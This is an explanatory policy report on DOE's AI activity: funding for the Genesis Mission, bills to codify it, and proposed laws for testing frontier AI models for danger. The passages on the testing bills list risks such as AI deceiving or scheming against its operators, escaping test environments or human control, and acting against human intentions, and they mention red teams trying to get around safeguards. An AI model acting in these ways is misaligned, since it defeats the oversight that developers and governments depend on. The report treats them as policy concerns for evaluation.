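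Almeida (2026) claimed on a vendor's blog that nuclear physicists at the laboratories had learned in March that their program budgets would fall by about a third because DOE was moving the money to Genesis. If this happened, Congress had not asked for it. The Senate Appropriations Committee states that the fiscal year 2026 law gave the Office of Science $8.4 billion, $160 million more than the year before, and rejected a cut that Trump had proposed.

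In a November 2026 interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis.

A vendor's blog is weak support for a figure as precise as a third. Part of the money also went to work DOE had already planned and then relabeled, since it had opened some of the December awards to applicants in 2024, before the mission existed. But the mission also includes new projects, and an office that takes these on with a nearly flat budget has to do less of something else, whether or not its head would call that diversion.

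### Bills to give the mission a statute

Gil said the mission needs more money for research from Congress and a bipartisan law codifying it if it is to last, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Two House bills would partly codify the mission.

Representative Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, introduced the GENESIS Act (H.R. 6360) on 2 December 2025, eight days after Trump signed the order. The bill would give the order "the force and effect of law," according to AIP's *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act* (2025), which lists two cosponsors, both Republicans, and no action after introduction. Kennedy's office presents the bill as a way to combine the laboratories' AI, data and researchers in one system in *Rep. Kennedy Introduces GENESIS Act to Accelerate Scientific Discovery Through Artificial Intelligence*.

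This would be a quick way to make the mission durable, because a later president could no longer end it just by signing an order. It should also protect the mission's funding from the objection in the House that Congress never authorized it. But a president wrote the order as instructions to his own department. It commits no money, so giving it the force of law would not fund the mission. Parts of the order are also out of date. DOE has already produced the list of challenges, and Congress would be ordering it to do so again.

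The American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) is a broader and more bipartisan attempt. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 27 April 2026. Section 251 is called "Department of Energy artificial intelligence research program," according to Bill Sponsor's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026). The main section of H.R. 9671 had the same title, but this is weak evidence that Lieu and Obernolte revived the earlier House bill, because Section 5501 also has that title and any bill amending it would probably repeat it.

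Section 251 is also a small part of a large bill, which covers subjects from AI testing at the Commerce Department to intimate images, whistleblowers and school teachers. The House referred that bill to seven committees, while H.R. 9671 went to one, which approved it within a week. A DOE program that few members object to could therefore be delayed for a long time by disagreement over matters unrelated to energy or science.

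AIP's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026) describes a narrower Senate bill, S. 4770, introduced in June 2026. The bill, which has cosponsors from both parties, would have DOE set up a central resource for biological data suited to AI. In effect, it would write into law, for biology only, the data work common to FASST, section 50404 and Genesis.

Any of these bills that Congress has not enacted will expire when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

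### The request for $1.2 billion

The administration asked for far more money in its fiscal year 2027 budget, which Trump submitted on 3 April 2026. It proposed $1.2 billion for a new DOE Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would oversee the Genesis Mission. That is half the annual amount S. 4664 originally authorized.

The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) explains that the proposal's $1.2 billion would come from unspent balances under the 2021 infrastructure law, which Congress had provided for other purposes. The same budget would cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, to $7.14 billion, with Genesis as a primary focus of the remaining funding, according to the office's *FY 2027 Request Narrative SC Overview*. Biological and environmental research would lose more than half its funding.

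The administration openly proposed shifting money toward AI and quantum research in 2027, whatever DOE did with its 2026 budget. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* puts the total for all of Gil's offices at $8.38 billion, an increase of only $116 million. The new office's $1.2 billion would have been slightly more than the Office of Science would have lost.

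The House Appropriations Committee left the $1.2 billion out of its bill, H.R. 9022, but still supported the mission. According to the committee's *FY27 Energy Water Bill Summary*, the bill would provide $8.525 billion for the Office of Science, $125 million more than in 2026, and more support for AI, including Genesis. Tom Cole, the committee's chairman, also cited support for Genesis as one of the bill's merits, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies. The committee may have objected mainly to the source of the money, since it also dropped $3.5 billion for power plants that would have come from the same infrastructure balances.

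The Senate Appropriations Committee released its draft in November 2026. Wilkinson reports that it too rejected the $1.2 billion request, and recommended a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. This is less than two-fifths of the request but more than one and a half times what H.R. 9671 would have authorized for a year. Unlike a simple appropriation, a ceiling also limits how much those offices could move into Genesis from other research. The figure is in the statement that accompanies the draft bill, and agencies usually follow such statements even when they aren't legally binding.

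Gil told Wilkinson that he had "no bigger priority in my life than Congress," and that he had been giving members of both parties demonstrations and technical help. IFP thinks DOE has made its own case harder to argue. Its report compares the mission's 26 challenges with the Manhattan Project's single goal, and recommends that Congress insist on fewer goals with measurable results before providing more money. When a member of the House Science Committee asked Gil in December 2025 how long the mission would take, he gave no timeframe but listed measures of success such as computing capacity and how many scientists adopt the models. H.R. 9671 would have required DOE to give Congress a strategic plan stating its goals and the resources it needed to meet them.

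In early December 2026 the House and Senate had not yet agreed on a final amount. DOE and the laboratories were operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire at midnight on 11 December.

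## Testing AI for danger at the Department of Energy

The research programs in these bills mostly concern AI that DOE would build or use. Some members of Congress also wanted the department to find out how dangerous AI built by others is. Their first bill called for DOE to lend its laboratories to another agency for this purpose. A 2025 bill would go much further by fining companies that refused to hand over their models.

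### Testbeds shared with NIST

Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico introduced the TEST AI Act (S. 3162) on 30 October 2023, the same day President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. One other Democrat and three Republicans joined him. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement standards, already had a duty to set up testbeds for trustworthy AI. The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2023* (2023) would have required NIST to coordinate that work with DOE, under a memorandum giving NIST and other agencies access to DOE's staff and facilities.

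The memorandum had to cover work by DOE's programs to help set up testbeds for safeguards against the misuse of AI, particularly its use to spread weapons of mass destruction. These would include a classified testbed if necessary. The work would also include assessing the risk of misuse every year and supporting federal oversight of AI.

Senator Luján's office argued in *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act* that DOE had the strongest technical expertise in AI of any federal agency, and was the only one with the computing and data to build and test advanced systems. The computing argument is stronger for building systems than for testing them, because evaluating a finished model takes far less computing than training one. Luján also had a local interest. According to his office's *Luján, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve AI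 Testing and Evaluation Systems*, he developed the bill with NIST, DOE and several laboratories, including Sandia and Los Alamos in his state.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill with a substitute amendment on 31 July 2024 but didn't report it until 17 December, as The Lobby News' *TEST AI Act of 2024* shows. The bill was still on the Senate calendar when the Congress ended 17 days later, so it expired.

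Luján tried again on 7 May 2025 with a much smaller bill, S. 1633. The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025) describes a pilot program to develop measurement standards for AI systems that federal agencies use. It drops the earlier bill's classified testbed and yearly assessments of misuse. A working group of at most ten people would decide what to measure, such as reliability, privacy and bias, and the Secretary of Energy would decide how much access to DOE the other agencies needed. The bill defines a testbed in almost the same words as Executive Order 14110, which has been revoked.

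### The risk program in the Manchin-Murkowski bill

S. 4664 used the word "testbed" more loosely, for almost any place to test a scientific theory or a new technology. It would have ordered testbeds for trying out new AI hardware, software and algorithms, to help DOE's engineers choose what to build. A separate program would have dealt with the risks of AI.

DOE would have run the risk program in consultation with the Defense, Homeland Security and Commerce Departments and the heads of national intelligence and the National Security Agency. Its general duty was to evaluate and reduce the safety and security risks of AI systems. The only specific product the bill demanded was a taxonomy of risks relevant to DOE's work, with no deadline. According to the U.S. Senate text from July 2024, it had to cover at least the ability of AI to:

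1. generate information at a given level of classification
2. help to generate information about nuclear weapons
3. help to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, or threats to nonproliferation, critical infrastructure or energy security
4. help to create malware and other cyber threats that seriously endanger national security
5. undermine public trust in AI or in national security
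6. deceive a human operator or a computer system, or otherwise work against an operator's goals
7. act with little or no human intervention in ways that conflict with human intentions

The committee's version added the vulnerability of AI systems themselves to hackers who compromise their data and to any other emerging or unforeseen risk the Secretary identified.

Classified information is a good reason to involve DOE. A model trained only on public material might work out something the government keeps secret, and a tester without a security clearance could not tell whether it had. Researchers can, however, study deception and unwanted autonomy without classified information. The bill also named alignment as a research subject and defined it as the field that tries to make AI systems behave as humans intend.

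These provisions would not have given DOE the power to demand companies' models, delay their release or fine anyone. The Secretary would only have had to "seek to establish partnerships" with private firms. DOE could have tested its own models, models that anyone can download, and any others that companies chose to provide.

### Compulsory testing in the Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. It would make DOE testing compulsory for the developers of the largest models. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025):

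1. An AI system counts as "advanced" if its developer used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it.
2. The developer of such a system must take part in DOE's testing program. If the Secretary asks, it must hand over materials that may include the code, the training data, details of the training and architecture, and the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves).
3. Nobody may release or sell an advanced system, or give outsiders access to it in any other way, without complying with these duties. This includes releasing it as open source.
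4. A violation costs at least $1 million a day.
5. DOE must set up the testing program within 90 days of enactment.
6. Within 360 days, the Secretary must send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, including recommendations on standards, certification and licensing, and must then update it every year.
7. The program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

The tests would measure how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident." That term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming," or deceiving the people who design or operate the system. DOE would have to use red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers and try at least as hard as real users would to get around a model's safeguards. It would also advise Congress on whether AI might come to exceed human abilities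 in most areas and escape human control. It would propose ways to prevent or manage this, possibly including nationalization.

Some of these categories would be hard to test for. An adverse incident also includes "a significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and healthy labor markets, which can't be observed in a laboratory because it depends on how millions of people use a model. Loss of control would be too easy to find, because its definition includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction," such as a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200.

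The bill authorizes no money, so DOE would have to start the program with existing resources. The duties on companies have no start date, so they would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, up to 90 days before there was a program to take part in.

### Taking part in a test and passing it

The bill requires developers to participate in testing and provide information, and DOE then gives them a report on the risks it found. It does not set safety criteria that a model must meet before release. If DOE found that a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, the developer could still release it without violating this bill, though other laws might stop it. Hawley said in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* that testing would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks." Some press coverage made the bill sound stricter than it is.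 Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a developer could not deploy a model until it met "the bill's required safety criteria."

DOE might have more leverage than this suggests, because the bill doesn't define participation or limit how long testing can take. A Secretary could argue that a company hasn't participated until the tests are finished, and so hold up a release for months. A company that disagreed and released its model anyway would risk fines of at least $365 million over a year, with no maximum.

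The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, was largely enthusiastic about the bill. Its review, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), praised the bill for taking superintelligence seriously but objected that it requires no disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a model internally. The objection is correct about the ban on deployment, which covers only access outside the developer's custody.

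It is less clear whether the duty to disclose applies before a model is released. The bill's definition of a developer includes someone "taking steps to initiate a training run," and the Secretary's right to ask for materials doesn't depend on a release, so DOE might be able to ask about a model in training. But no company would have to tell DOE that it was training one, so the department might not know to ask.

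### What 10²⁶ operations means

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a total for the whole training run. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, though the real rate depends on the chip and on how efficiently the developer uses it. Then 30,000 chips would perform 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the threshold in about 96 days. With 100,000 chips, it would take about 29 days.

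It isn't possible to give an exact number of models above the threshold, because developers often don't publish how much computing they used. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026), a Deseret News article about a related bill, names five companies that have probably used that much: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. This suggests at least five models, and probably more because these companies replace their models often. (The article gives the threshold as operations per second, which must be a slip. Reaching that speed would take about 100 million of DOE's exascale computers.)

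Training computation is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to build better models with fewer operations. A developer can also save computation by training on a stronger model's answers. Andrew Caprio, a congressional aide quoted in the same article, said the Chinese company DeepSeek did this by asking American models millions of questions. A model trained this way might have dangerous abilities and still fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

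Under S. 2938, the Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. This would stop DOE from expanding its own authority, but it would also make an outdated threshold slow to fix.

### The choice between DOE and the Commerce Department

The government already has an AI testing body in the Commerce Department: NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Congress has never formally authorized it, as FedScoop noted. Section 101 of the American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516), the broad Lieu-Obernolte bill from April 2026, would do so on very different terms from S. 2938:

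| Subject | S. 2938 | Section 101 of H.R. 8516 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | DOE | CAISI |
| Companies' participation | Compulsory above 10²⁶ operations | Voluntary |
| Penalty for refusing | At least $1 million a day | None |
| Use of companies' information | Helps to shape future regulation | No agency may use it to regulate the company that shared it |
| Money | No amount | $10 million for fiscal year 2027 |
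| Duration | Seven years | Six years |

The bill text published by Representative Lieu's office limits the use of information that companies give CAISI, which should make them more willing to cooperate. The limit could also restrict the government's response if a company volunteered a model that turned out to be dangerous. It is arguable whether the limit would also cover CAISI's own test results.

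The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), which deals only with CAISI, has advanced further. The House Science Committee approved it 29-0 on 25 June 2026, after adding work on standards for AI agents and on AI that does AI research. The committee's summary of the bill mentions no duty for companies to submit models. The bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress had provided up to $10 million for 2026. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because he didn't yet know the right amount.

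The best argument for having DOE test models is that its weapons laboratories employ most of the people who can judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons would work. The laboratories also have far more computing power than CAISI. DOE requested $880 million for weapons simulation and computing in fiscal year 2025, which is 88 times CAISI's maximum funding for 2026.

This argument covers only some of the risks in S. 2938. A Democratic aide on the Senate Commerce Committee divided the work differently in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The aide said testing whether AI can help with nuclear or biological weapons might need "national security expertise," while outside testers might be suited to checking whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments.

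There are also reasons not to have DOE do this testing. The department knows scientific models better than commercial ones. Rick Stevens of Argonne doubted that DOE should lead on regulating AI, even while he was asking Congress for a very large AI program at the department.

Another concern is theft. DOE might hold the weights of every leading American model, and anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards. Divyansh Kaushik was discussing classified models when he warned of a "single point of attack", but the warning would apply here too. The laboratories protect nuclear weapon designs, so they are better prepared than most agencies. However, S. 2938 contains no rules for protecting what companies submit, and Senator Barrasso had already complained about Chinese espionage at the laboratories.

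If Congress passed both S. 2938 and a CAISI bill, two departments could test the same models with different methods. The TEST AI Act's memorandum could have avoided this by having NIST lead the work and use DOE's laboratories. H.R. 8516 would help slightly by requiring NIST to coordinate with the Secretary of Energy when it sets up the center.

DOE would also have a conflict of interest. It leads the Genesis Mission, which depends on computing and model access from AI companies, and S. 2938 would have it test some of the same companies' products. Congress dealt with a similar conflict in 1974, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The commission's research and promotion work later passed to DOE. The Commerce Department has a similar conflict, since its job is to promote American business.

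Voluntary review also has drawbacks. In Executive Order 14409, the Trump administration created a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. In August 2026, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats called its standards for judging national security risk opaque (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). S. 2938 would not fully solve that problem, because it leaves the design of the tests to DOE and classifies at least some of them.

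### A stalled bill and a narrower alternative

The Senate sent S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee, which oversees NIST, although the Energy Committee had handled S. 4664. AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists only one cosponsor, Blumenthal. The Commerce Committee had taken no action on the bill by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

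Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, after AI agents had hacked into public websites. They wrote in a letter that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

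Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, also wants testing of frontier models, but with NIST setting the standards. She published a framework for this in October 2026, without legislative text. Roll Call noted then that she could return as the committee's chair if Democrats took the Senate in the midterm elections. Her return could improve the prospects for compulsory testing but make DOE less likely to run it.

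A House bill would give DOE only the part of AI testing that it is best qualified to do, which is evaluating nuclear risks. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the ATOMIC Act (H.R. 9965) on 27 July 2026. The U.S. House's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026) would have the NNSA set up a program to evaluate advanced AI for these risks, including giving useful help to someone trying to build a nuclear weapon, generating secret weapons data, and scheming that involves nuclear weapons or facilities.

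The laboratories would test models before public release, KSL reported. The bill would apply to companies that had spent $2 billion on AI development in five years or had passed the 10²⁶ threshold, so a large developer could not avoid coverage just by training more efficiently. It also includes protections for trade secrets, which S. 2938 does not. Caprio, who works for Maloy, described the bill as research and said it was "not putting guardrails" on AI.

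Another House bill from 2026 also proposes shared testbeds, as Luján did in 2023. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the bill would have NIST and DOE work with federal laboratories and companies to evaluate AI models' capabilities and weaknesses, and organize a hackathon to test the models in public.
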